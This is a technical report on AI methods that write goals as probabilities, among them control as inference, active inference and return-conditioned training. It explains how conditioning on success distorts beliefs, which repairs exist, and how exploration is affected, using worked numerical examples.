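# Blurring beliefs and desires in control as inference, return-conditioned training and prompted predictors

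## Beliefs, desires and the methods that write goals as probabilities

Several methods in artificial intelligence express a goal as a probability. The system computes which actions are likely on the assumption that a run of behaviour went well, instead of searching for actions that raise a score. Control as inference, active inference, reward-weighted training, return-conditioned policies and language models prompted to imitate an expert all do some version of this. The approach is convenient because machine learning is very good at prediction, and designers can reuse its tools for choosing actions. But the same probabilities then represent both what the system expects and what it wants, which causes problems when the system cannot tell the two apart.

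### What beliefs do and what desires do

Here, a belief is a system's estimate of how the world is or will be, and a desire is whatever the system is disposed to bring about. Neither word implies consciousness. A thermostat has a simple version of both, with its temperature reading as the belief and its set point as the desire. The reading should match the room's actual temperature, and the heating should bring the room to the set point. If a fault raises the reading to the set point while the room is cold, the heating stays off and the room stays cold.

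Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the desirer would have it. In Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if "butter" is on both and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote.

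Beliefs and desires also work together. According to the most widely held theory of desire, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Desire is therefore defined partly in terms of belief, and a desire guides action well only when the beliefs it relies on are sound. Someone who believes there is a mango in the fridge only because she wants one will go to the fridge when she should have gone to the shop.

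Some philosophers have tried to merge beliefs and desires by treating a desire as a belief that something is good. David Lewis argued that this leads to contradictions within ordinary decision theory, because a rational agent who receives new evidence revises beliefs and desires by different rules. Others have replied with different formulations of the idea, and the dispute is still open.

### Expected utility

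Decision theory turns the division of labour into arithmetic. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent prefers that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for a walker deciding about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, and so the walker should take it.

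Now suppose the wish for a dry walk raises the walker's forecast of dry weather from 0.4 to 0.6. Leaving the umbrella now scores 6 (0.6 × 10), so the walker goes out without it, although the actual chance of rain has not changed. Because the choice depends only on the product of the two numbers, the walker would have made the same choice with a forecast of 0.4 and a stronger preference for free hands (0.4 × 15). Someone who sees only that the walker left without an umbrella cannot tell whether the forecast or the preference changed.

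Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, which sets out the best-known theory of this kind, keeps beliefs and desires from influencing each other. Savage distinguished *states*, the features of the world that the agent does not control and is uncertain about, from *outcomes*, the things that matter to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this serves to "neatly separate desire and belief". Two of Savage's axioms maintain the separation. One requires that an agent who would rather stake a small prize on rain than on a coin toss should do the same with a large prize, so that the size of the prize doesn't affect how likely the agent thinks rain is. The other requires that learning which state is actual should not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Engineers have a counterpart in the separation principle, a family of results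 on when a controller can estimate first and choose afterwards without any loss of performance.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn behaviour from numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, described fully enough to predict what may come next. An *action* is what the system does in that state, and a *reward* is the number it receives for doing so. A *trajectory* is one complete run, from the first state to the last, and the *return* is its total reward. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the *behaviour policy* is the one that produced a set of past data. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state after an action.

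The usual aim in reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Reward plays the role of utility, but Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward is a known function supplied from outside. The standard set-up therefore represents desire separately from belief, in the reward function.

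How likely a trajectory is depends on both the system and the world. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes it as a product:

p(trajectory) = p(first state) × Π [ policy(action | state) × p(next state | state, action) ],

with one bracket for each time step. The policy terms are the system's to set. The dynamics terms are not, and a system that changes them has only changed its opinion of the world. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, build their criticism of several recent methods on this point. An agent has complete control over its actions and often very little over what follows from them, yet these methods train one model on states, actions and rewards as a single stream of data, much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. Nothing in such a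 stream marks which entries the system will later be free to choose.

Two pieces of probability complete the kit. The *conditional probability* P(B | A) is the share of the cases with A in which B also holds, that is, P(A and B) / P(A). *Bayes' rule* turns a conditional probability round:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B).

It takes a person from how often an illness produces a symptom to how likely the illness is once the symptom has appeared.

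### A two-action example

Villaflor and colleagues introduce their argument, which they later test in simulated driving, with a problem small enough to solve by hand. It has one starting state and two actions. Each action has two equally likely outcomes, and the run then ends, so the return is a single reward.

| | Coin falls well (1/2) | Coin falls badly (1/2) | Average return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
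| Action 1 | +10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Action 2 | +6 | +4 | 5 | +4 |

Action 2 is better than action 1 on average and in the worst case, but action 1 is better in the best case. The past data come from a behaviour policy that picked between the actions at random, so each of the four results makes up about a quarter of the records.

Suppose someone draws one record and learns only that its return was above zero. Three of the four possible results meet this condition, and one of those three came from action 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action 1 is (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3, down from 1/2. Learning the return also changes the estimate for the coin, because if the record shows action 1, the probability that the coin landed favourably rises from 1/2 to 1.

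Both conclusions are correct about a finished run. Applying the second to the next run would be a mistake, because action 1 will again lose ten points half the time. Methods that write goals as probabilities make this kind of "given that it went well" calculation about runs that have not happened yet. Whether this causes harm depends on which of the updated numbers the system then uses.

### Five families of methods

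Levine lists several advantages of control as inference: designers can use many approximation techniques from statistics, the system explores different actions without a separate mechanism for it, and the same model can also be used in reverse to infer someone's rewards from their behaviour. Other families of methods are appealing because they are simple. They need only ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, and they avoid the unstable process of estimating how valuable each state is.

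Control as inference adds an invented yes-or-no variable, the *optimality variable*, to every time step and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer the actions as if it had observed "yes" at every step. Rawat's version first divides the reward by a number called the *temperature*, so a lower temperature gives the reward more weight.

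Active inference grew out of neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston. The system stores its preferences as expectations about what it will observe, with no separate reward, and acts to make its observations match those expectations. On this account, an animal expects to be at a healthy temperature, so it moves into the shade when it gets too hot.

Reward-weighted likelihood means training a model to imitate past behaviour, with better-rewarded examples counting for more. In the simplest version, the designers keep the successes and discard the rest, a routine step in training today's language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". A related technique adds a *KL penalty*, which penalises the model for drifting away from the distribution it started with. A small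 change in training can turn an estimate into a preference. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that a classifier that learns from plain frequencies has no goal, but one whose designers give double weight to one class has a preference. If the two classes are equally common, the favoured one then comes out at two thirds, which still looks like a probability but is wrong as a forecast.

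A return-conditioned policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the return that followed. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes how the return comes from the data during training, while at run time the user enters the return they want. The input that recorded an outcome in training is therefore used to request one, as if Anscombe's detective's list were used as a shopping list.

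The last family of methods starts from a *predictor*, a model trained only to predict what comes next in its data, such as a language model before any further training. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that such a model is not goal-directed with respect to the text it learned from. But people wrote that text to pursue their own aims, so a prompt that sets up a goal will often lead the model to imitate goal-seeking behaviour. For example, a user who wants excellent code can introduce it as the work of an excellent programmer and let the model continue.

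### Three ways of mixing

The families share their faults unevenly, and it helps to have names for the faults before looking at the methods one at a time.

One problem is that *assumed success changes the estimate of chance events*. Levine notes that in control as inference, a single excellent possibility can dominate the value of an action even when the likely results are terrible. Villaflor and colleagues call the resulting behaviour *optimism bias*. Russo explains that successful runs contain both good actions and lucky draws, and a system that imitates them can repeat the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". The problem disappears where there is no luck. When a language model picks a word, that word is always added to its text, so no chance event comes between the choice and its result. Russo is also less worried about the practice than its critics are. He proves that when success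 is a plain yes or no, exactly imitating the successful runs never lowers the success rate, and that where this fails, it does so by hardly changing the behaviour.

Another fault arises when a system takes its own actions as evidence. In a hospital's records, a strong drug is a sign of a very sick patient, because the doctor examined the patient before prescribing. A model that writes the prescription itself learns nothing about the patient by doing so. Researchers call it *self-delusion* when the model treats its own prescription as evidence that the patient is very sick. The remedy depends on distinguishing *conditioning*, which is updating on an observed fact, from *intervening*, which is setting a variable oneself and gives no evidence about that variable's usual causes. Decision theorists have long argued over the same point. Richard Jeffrey reads P_A(o) in the expected utility formula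 as ordinary conditional probability, so that an act counts as evidence about the world, while Savage's followers count only what the act would cause. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi go further and object to people assigning probabilities to their own options while deciding, as most of the methods above routinely do.

Finally, *expectations can come to work as goals*. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. The belief causes the fault, though the player never wanted it. Active inference uses this route from expectation to action by design, but it can also arise in a forecaster without anyone intending it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a forecast can change what it predicts once people act on it, and that a system which takes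 this into account may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, if a widely trusted model puts the odds of a bank run at ninety per cent, depositors may well respond by withdrawing their money, which would cause the run.

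## Control as inference: how assuming success distorts the model of the world

Levine's tutorial remains the standard account of control as inference. It shows that inferring actions from assumed success agrees with ordinary planning in deterministic environments, and explains why the two differ when outcomes are partly random.

### From rewards to probabilities

Levine writes O_t = 1 when the optimality variable marks time step t as "optimal", and gives this the probability

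p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)),

where s_t is the state, a_t the action and r the reward. A reward of 0 makes the step certain to count as optimal, a reward of −1 gives a probability of 0.37, and −5 gives 0.007. Positive rewards would give probabilities above one, so Levine either subtracts the largest possible reward from all of them or treats exp(r) as a bare weight. Neither choice changes the answer, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

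Levine starts with all actions equally likely, so the policy terms in a trajectory's probability are constant. For a run in which every step was optimal, Bayes' rule then gives

p(trajectory | all O_t = 1) ∝ [ p(s_1) × Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ] × exp( Σ r(s_t, a_t) ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The bracket measures how readily the world produces the trajectory, and the exponential measures how well it pays. One extra unit of total reward makes a trajectory 2.7 times as probable. A trajectory can therefore come out as probable because it happens often or because it would be welcome, and the final number doesn't record which.

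To get from trajectories to a choice of action, the method works backwards from the end of the run. Let β_t(s, a) be the probability that every step from t onwards will be optimal if the system takes action a in state s. At the last step this is just exp(r). At earlier steps it is the probability that the present step is optimal, multiplied by the average probability that the rest will be:

β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s' | s, a) β_{t+1}(s').

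The sum is over the possible next states s', and β_{t+1}(s') is the average of β_{t+1}(s', a') over the actions a' available in s'. Levine calls the β values *backward messages*. The system chooses each action with a probability proportional to its message.

Levine writes the logarithms of the messages, log β_t(s, a) and log β_t(s), as Q(s, a) and V(s), the usual symbols in reinforcement learning for the value of an action and the value of a state. Apart from a constant, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), with the sum taken over actions, which is a "soft" maximum of the action values. Two actions with values 5 and 0 give a state value of 5.007, almost exactly the higher of the two, while values of 0.5 and 0 give 0.97, because both actions add substantially to the sum.

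### Where inference and planning agree

If every action leads to exactly one next state, the sum in the backward message has a single term, and taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s').

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of planning, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The bracket in the trajectory posterior now only rules out impossible trajectories, so reward alone determines the ranking of the rest. Levine shows that the resulting policy maximises expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Dividing the reward by a low temperature shrinks the entropy term, and the policy approaches the ordinary optimum.

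*What type of inference is planning?* (2024) compares several kinds of inference and finds that looking for the single most probable trajectory is a legitimate way to plan when the dynamics are deterministic. That method fails when there are chance events. Even a version that averages over the chance events and then picks the most probable sequence of actions is optimal only for an agent that cannot react to what happens, like a driver who must keep to a planned route even when a road is closed. Levine's method avoids this limitation because it produces a policy, which can react, but it has a different problem.

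### What chance does to the calculation

When an action has several possible results, taking the logarithm of the backward message gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s' | s, a) exp(V(s')).

An ordinary planner would add the average of V(s'). This system instead exponentiates the values, averages them and takes the logarithm, which gives the best outcome far more weight than its probability justifies. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of earning 20 and otherwise earns nothing. Its average reward is 0.00002, but its Q-value is about 6.2, so the system rates it above a certain reward of 6.

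Conditioning on success also changes the dynamics. The system's probability for the next state changes from p(s' | s, a) to p(s' | s, a, all O_t = 1), which is higher for states from which success is likely. If the starting state is uncertain, its probabilities shift in the same way. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the effect as a bias towards trajectories in which chance events bring about the goal, even when the agent has little control over them.

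On Levine's reading of the equations, the system behaves as if it could change the dynamics but was penalized for every departure from the true ones. At temperature 1, the penalty for assuming that an event of probability p will happen is log(1/p) units of reward. This is 0.69 for a favourable coin toss and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event, which is why the lottery above is worth 20 − 13.8 = 6.2. These penalties are small relative to large rewards, and they don't depend on whether the system can influence the event.

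### The two-action example again

In Villaflor and colleagues' example, action 1 gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 gives +6 or +4 with equal probability. At temperature 1, the weight of action 1 is the average of e^10 and e^−10, about 11,013, and the weight of action 2 is the average of e^6 and e^4, about 229. The exact posterior therefore gives action 1 a probability of 98 per cent, although its average reward is zero. Given action 1 and success, it also puts the probability of the −10 reward at about two in a billion, when the true probability is one half.

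Averaging the rewards first gives quite different weights: e^0 = 1 for action 1 and e^5 = 148 for action 2.

| | Exact posterior, temperature 1 | Average first, temperature 1 | Exact posterior, temperature 10 | Average first, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 | 98% | 0.7% | 48% | 38% |
| Probability of action 2 | 2% | 99.3% | 52% | 62% |
| Assumed chance that action 1 pays +10 | over 99.9999% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
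| Average return really earned | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The rule is to average over chance before exponentiating. The same order of operations matters when designers use exponentiated rewards to weight training data.

Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for following the rule, because the exact posterior starts to favour action 2 only at a temperature of about 8, where it barely distinguishes between the actions. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. As it approaches zero, the exact posterior settles on the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is, whereas a system that averages first settles on the action with the best average.

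The wrong order does more harm with some rewards than with others. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) considers a choice between two actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0, with different probabilities. If one action always gives 1 and the other does so half the time, the exact posterior chooses the better action 59 per cent of the time, and averaging first raises this to 62 per cent. Both methods rank the actions correctly because the possible rewards are the same, so the action more likely to give 1 always ranks higher. The ranking can reverse when the action with the lower average reward has the higher maximum reward, as in the table.

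### Distorted beliefs or a taste for risk

Control engineers knew the log-of-averaged-exponentials formula long before anyone derived it from optimality variables. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, trace it to risk-sensitive control, a method that David Jacobson introduced. An engineer using this method minimises

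−(1/σ) log E[ exp(−σ × total cost) ],

where E stands for the average over chance and σ is a number the engineer picks. A positive σ makes the controller seek risk, a negative σ makes it avoid risk, and as σ approaches zero only the average cost counts. Control as inference in its exact form is the risk-seeking case, with σ equal to one divided by the temperature.

This offers a defence of the exact method. Someone who knows the coin is fair, but who values R points at exp(R), would also rank action 1 far above action 2. On this reading, the beliefs are accurate and only the desires are unusual. As with the walker who left without an umbrella, we cannot tell from the choices alone which description is right.

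The descriptions do lead to different decisions when someone uses the forecasts for another purpose. Suppose a maintenance team orders spare parts based on the planner's forecast of how often runs with action 1 go wrong. Half of these runs will go wrong, but a team that takes its figure from the conditioned dynamics will order almost no parts.

The exact method is hard to justify even as an attitude to risk, because no one chose that attitude. An engineer who sets σ decides how much risk to accept, whereas designers using control as inference usually adjust the temperature to control how random the policy is. The temperature also determines how much risk the system accepts, and no temperature makes it cautious. Levine warns that the resulting policies can lead to disastrous outcomes, and does not defend the optimism.

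### The repair: freezing the dynamics

Levine's solution is to forbid the system from changing anything except its policy. The starting state and the dynamics must keep their true probabilities, and the system looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the "successful" ones under that constraint. Working backwards as before now gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s' | s, a) V(s'),

which averages first. V is still the soft maximum over actions, so the system remains slightly random in what it does, but it no longer applies a soft maximum to the weather.

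Levine calls the step "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from simply writing down a model and conditioning on the evidence. He then shows that it is a case of *structured variational inference*, which approximates a complicated distribution with the best member of a simpler family. Here the family contains only distributions with the true dynamics.

The label is accurate, but the restriction serves an unusual purpose. Statisticians usually restrict the family to make the computation feasible, and they count any remaining gap between the approximation and the exact answer as a loss. In the two-action example at temperature 1, the repaired policy falls short of the exact posterior by a factor of 75 on the standard measure of fit. This makes it a poor approximation to the posterior, but the departure is also what makes it a good policy. Choosing the restriction requires knowing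 which variables the system controls. The optimality variables don't contain that information, so the designer has to supply it.

Russo observes that practical algorithms for uncertain environments, such as the widely used Soft Actor-Critic, come from the repaired version, so objections to the exact posterior don't apply to them directly. The objections are a warning to anyone who conditions a model of trajectories on success and uses the result as is.

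Tolpin proposes a different repair that uses no optimality variables. He treats the whole policy as the unknown quantity and gives each policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected return. Chance events affect the weights only through J, which averages over them, so conditioning cannot change their probabilities. The system then draws a policy at random according to these weights and follows it.

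Tolpin's comparison with the frozen-dynamics version shows that freezing the dynamics still leaves a preference that isn't in the reward. In his example, action 2 ends the run with a reward of 1, while action 1 earns nothing and returns the system to the start with probability ρ. Whatever ρ is, Tolpin's method has a 73 per cent chance of selecting the policy that always takes action 2. With frozen dynamics and ρ = 0.9, solving his equation shows that the system takes action 2 on only 22 per cent of its visits to the start. Each return offers another choice, and the entropy term rewards having choices, so the method creates a preference for going back. This does little harm here, since the system gets many attempts and still collects the reward in about 74 per cent of runs.

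### Optimism on purpose

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) deliberately train an agent's simulator to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because they think this will make the agent explore.

Their agents have two main parts, a *world model* and a policy. The world model is a neural network that learns from real experience to predict what will happen next, and the policy trains on trajectories that the world model generates. This arrangement has a weakness, because the policy's actions determine which data the world model learns from. If early experience makes a good action look bad, the policy avoids it, and the data that would correct the mistake never arrive. The agent then settles into behaviour that fits its model but gets less reward than it could.

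In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed a correction that selects a model by its fit to the data plus a bonus for the reward that the best policy could earn if the model were true. They proved that the agent ends up with the true dynamics and an optimal policy if the bonus shrinks to zero more slowly than one divided by the number of observations.

Mete and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks by adding a term to the world model's training loss:

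−α Σ A × log p(s' | s, a),

where the sum runs over an imagined trajectory and A, the *advantage*, measures how much better a step turned out than expected. They add a second term that keeps the predictions from becoming too narrow. Standard policy training uses the same formula with the probability of the action in place of the probability of the next state. The world model thus receives, in a small dose, the training signal that normally shapes what an agent does. The dose is very small, with α set to 0.0001.

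The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 video games in which an agent gets about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human player gets 100 per cent. DreamerV3, an established agent of this type, averaged 97 per cent, and the optimistic version averaged 153 per cent over ten runs per game.

The average makes the method look better than it is, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the gain. The optimistic version scored higher in 14 games, lower in 11 and the same in one. In Krull the mean score doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs produced the improvement and the typical run got worse. The gain in Up N Down is more reliable, since the median there more than tripled. With STORM, another world-model agent, the average rose only from 76 to 81 per cent.

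The better evidence comes from games with rare rewards, where exploration should matter. On Private Eye, the optimistic DreamerV3 scored nearly twice as high as the original after 40 million samples. On Freeway, the optimistic STORM scored points, which the original never did. But strong optimism was harmful, and performance on a pole swing-up task collapsed when α was 0.1.

Experience can correct this kind of optimism, unlike the kind that conditioning on success produces. An agent that wrongly expects a high reward from an untried action will try it and find out. But an agent that expects a fair coin to land favourably will keep expecting this after being wrong, because control as inference applies the distortion again each time the agent plans, even when it knows the dynamics exactly. Mete and colleagues slightly reduce this difference by keeping α constant instead of shrinking it as the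 1982 proof requires, so some bias remains however much data the agent collects. They concede that a constant is probably too simple.

### The probability of being optimal

The other main criticism of control as inference also concerns exploration, and freezing the dynamics does not address it. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) consider an agent that has to learn the rewards and dynamics of its environment. Given what the agent has seen so far, each action has some probability of being the best one. Control as inference computes its "probability of optimality" from estimated rewards and ignores how uncertain those estimates are, so it is a different quantity despite the similar name.

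The paper illustrates this with a problem that has one state, one step per episode and N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives +2 or always gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent plays many episodes, and its *regret* is how much less total reward it gets than an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start.

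The sensible plan is to try action 2 first. If it gives +2, the agent keeps choosing it and loses nothing. If it gives −2, the agent loses 3 points compared with action 1 and switches permanently. When both cases are equally likely, the average regret, called the *Bayes regret*, is 1.5. No method can have a worst-case regret below 3.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, comes close. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs and does what would be best in that world. In this example, it tries action 2 with probability one half in each episode until it learns whether the action is good. If action 2 is bad, the single trial adds 3 to the regret. If it is good, the agent goes one episode on average without trying it, which adds 1. The Bayes regret is therefore 2, and the worst-case regret is still 3.

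Soft Q-learning, the learning algorithm that follows from the repaired version of control as inference, fares much worse. It weights each action by exp(β × estimated reward), where β is one divided by the temperature. The estimate for action 2 is the average of +2 and −2, which is 0. With 100 actions and β = 1, the agent picks action 2 about once in 270 episodes, even though that action has a one-half probability of being the best. The agent makes 98.6 per cent of its choices among the 98 actions that pay 0.999, none of which can be optimal, since action 1 is certain to pay more. Lowering the temperature makes the agent follow its estimates more closely, so it is less likely to learn what action 2 pays. At β = 10, it would try action 2 about once in two million episodes. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that regret grows in proportion to the number of actions at the best temperature, and typically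 exponentially at others.

The same pattern appears in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and must move right every time, for a small penalty, to reach the only reward in the far corner. An agent that moves at random reaches it about once in 2^N attempts on a grid of size N. Thompson sampling handled large grids but soft Q-learning did not, both with simple tables and with small neural networks. However, O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the inference framework are easy to build and often perform extremely well where exploration is not the obstacle.

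*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) identifies a related problem. If a hidden state drifts with Gaussian noise and the model exponentiates rewards in the usual way, the size of the drift adds only a constant, which cancels out. The agent would then plan equally far ahead in a stable world and a volatile one. To avoid this, the paper replaces the exponential with an S-shaped function.

### K-learning and its successors

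O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a modest change fixes the framework. Their method, *K-learning*, weights each action by the average of exp(β × Q) over everything the agent still considers possible, where Q is the action's true but unknown value. In the problem above, action 2's weight is the average of exp(2β) and exp(−2β). At β = 10 with 100 actions, the agent chooses action 2 about 99 per cent of the time. The Bayes regret is at most 2.2.

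K-learning exponentiates before averaging, the same order that caused the problem with the coin. That order works here because the average is over what the agent doesn't know, which a single trial reveals. After that trial, action 2 has a known value, and the agent stops giving it credit for what it might have been. In longer problems, the agent adds to each action's expected reward a bonus that shrinks as it takes that action more often. It still averages over chance events before exponentiating, so its optimism about what it doesn't know doesn't extend to luck. Its proven regret bound matches the best one for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

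*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) then worked out what "the probability of being optimal" should mean when a run has many steps. Its example is a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave with no reward or penalty, or take a tiny penalty to move right. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way.

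An agent that computes the probability that moving right is best gets one half at every state, so it leaves with probability one half each time. It needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end. On a long chain, it sets off and then leaves partway in nearly half of its episodes, although this is not optimal in either possible world. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead use the probability that an action is best given that all the earlier ones were. This is still one half at the first state, but it is one after the agent has moved right once, because moving right was optimal only if the final reward is +1. The agent then needs two episodes on average to reach the end.

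This also conditions on success, and it is harmless because the agent uses the result only to keep its plan consistent. The agent's forecast for the last state remains one half until it gets there.

Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. For each state and action, λ is the probability that the agent will reach that state and take that action. The method chooses these probabilities to maximise the sum of

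λ × ( expected reward + σ √(−2 log λ) ),

where σ measures how uncertain the agent is about the reward. The second term plays the parts of both an exploration bonus and an entropy term. Both vanish as σ goes to zero, so an agent that knows its environment simply maximises expected reward. In the frozen-dynamics version, by contrast, the agent stays equally random however much it has learned. VAPOR also ties the earlier methods together. Thompson sampling draws from the exact distribution that VAPOR approximates, and K-learning is very nearly VAPOR with a single temperature for all states and actions.

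VAPOR solved DeepSea faster than both as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched a standard agent's best score with about half as much play, and it needed about two thirds as much play as the same agent with an ordinary entropy term. The Atari results suggest that the correction matters beyond toy problems, though the simplified version drops part of the entropy term and sets the temperatures by a rule of thumb.

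Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, keep the optimality variable and place an "uncertainty" variable beside it. If P_U is the probability that the agent is in unfamiliar territory, the agent acts on the reward

(1 − P_U) × estimated reward + P_U × uncertainty.

In unfamiliar states, Ma and Lee's agent mostly seeks information and disregards its unreliable reward estimates. As P_U falls, it shifts to earning reward. Other methods add a bonus to the estimate without reducing the weight given to a bad estimate. Ma and Lee prove that their agent's regret is close to the lowest that any method could guarantee.

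Each of these methods adds something that control as inference lacks, and textbooks now acknowledge the omission. Kevin Murphy notes in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that his treatment leaves out uncertainty about the environment, and that handling it requires additional techniques.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) have since shown in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that no choice of temperature can make up for it. At any fixed temperature, an agent that uses control as inference keeps taking every action with at least some minimum probability, so it keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest can abandon the best action for good after early bad luck. In a task with only four states,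 two actions and two steps, the chance of this is at least 1 in 24.

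## Active inference: preferences stored as expectations

Of the methods in this report, active inference goes furthest in turning desires into beliefs. Control as inference keeps the goal in a variable separate from the model of the world, whereas active inference stores a preferred outcome as one the agent expects to observe. The agent then acts to make that expectation come true. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), the value of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability, so value is not represented separately.

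### How a preference becomes a probability

Let o be an observation and r(o) the reward that comes with it. The agent's prior over observations is

p̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o)),

where the tilde marks the distribution as deliberately biased. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) uses this form with an adjustable temperature, and describes an agent who "believes that her actions will lead to good outcomes".

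In the two-action example, action 1 yields +10 or −10 and action 2 yields +6 or +4. The biased prior gives +10 a probability of 98 per cent, although neither action produces it more than half the time. The prior is therefore a very bad forecast, but it works as a preference because it ranks the four outcomes correctly.

To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a score called the *expected free energy*, and lower scores are better. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, split it into two terms:

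G(plan) = − E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s | o, plan) ‖ q(s | plan) ) ].

The first term, the value term, is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second is the information term, where q(s | plan) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state s under the plan, q(s | o, plan) is the same forecast after seeing o, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A plan scores well on this term if its observations are likely to change the agent's forecast of s. Other papers group the same quantities as *risk*, the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes, and *ambiguity*, the expected vagueness of the observations.

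The agent takes both averages over the observations it predicts for the plan, using its ordinary model of the world. The biased prior supplies only the numbers being averaged, so the agent averages rewards before it exponentiates anything. In the example, the value term favours action 2 by 5 points, and the information terms are equal because each action resolves one coin toss. If the agent picks plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it takes action 2 99.3 per cent of the time, as control as inference does once its dynamics are frozen. Active inference therefore has no optimism bias in this example, even though it mixes beliefs and desires the most openly of these theories.

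### What the information term does

A control-as-inference agent explores only by acting randomly, whereas an active inference agent looks for information on purpose. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested how much this matters in a small maze. One of two places is the goal, and the agent doesn't know which. It can visit a cue that reveals the answer, but doing so uses up a step and then moves the agent to a random place. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching a wrong place, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. The agent also sets how reliably its movements work, and the full reward requires the highest setting.

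| Planner | Visited the cue | Right goal | Safe exit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Preferences, with a correction for luck | 0% | 44% | 0% | −0.12 |
| Preferences and information terms | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0.97 |
| The same, but later actions cannot depend on what the agent finds | 100% | 1% | 43% | −0.06 |
| Standard expected free energy over fixed action sequences | 55% | 12% | 46% | 0.07 |
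| Sophisticated Inference (tree search) | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0.93 |

The successful planners value information and can plan to react to it. Planners that only value information often visit the cue but can rarely use what they learn there.

The second row shows that a correction can remove one error and still leave a bad plan. It stops the planner from counting on lucky noise, but the planner gambles on a goal it hasn't located, which is worth 0 on average, when the safe exit is worth 0.33. A likely reason is that the set-up lets planned later actions depend on where the goal is, even if the agent hasn't looked. The planner would then be assuming knowledge it won't have, a different kind of optimism from assuming luck.

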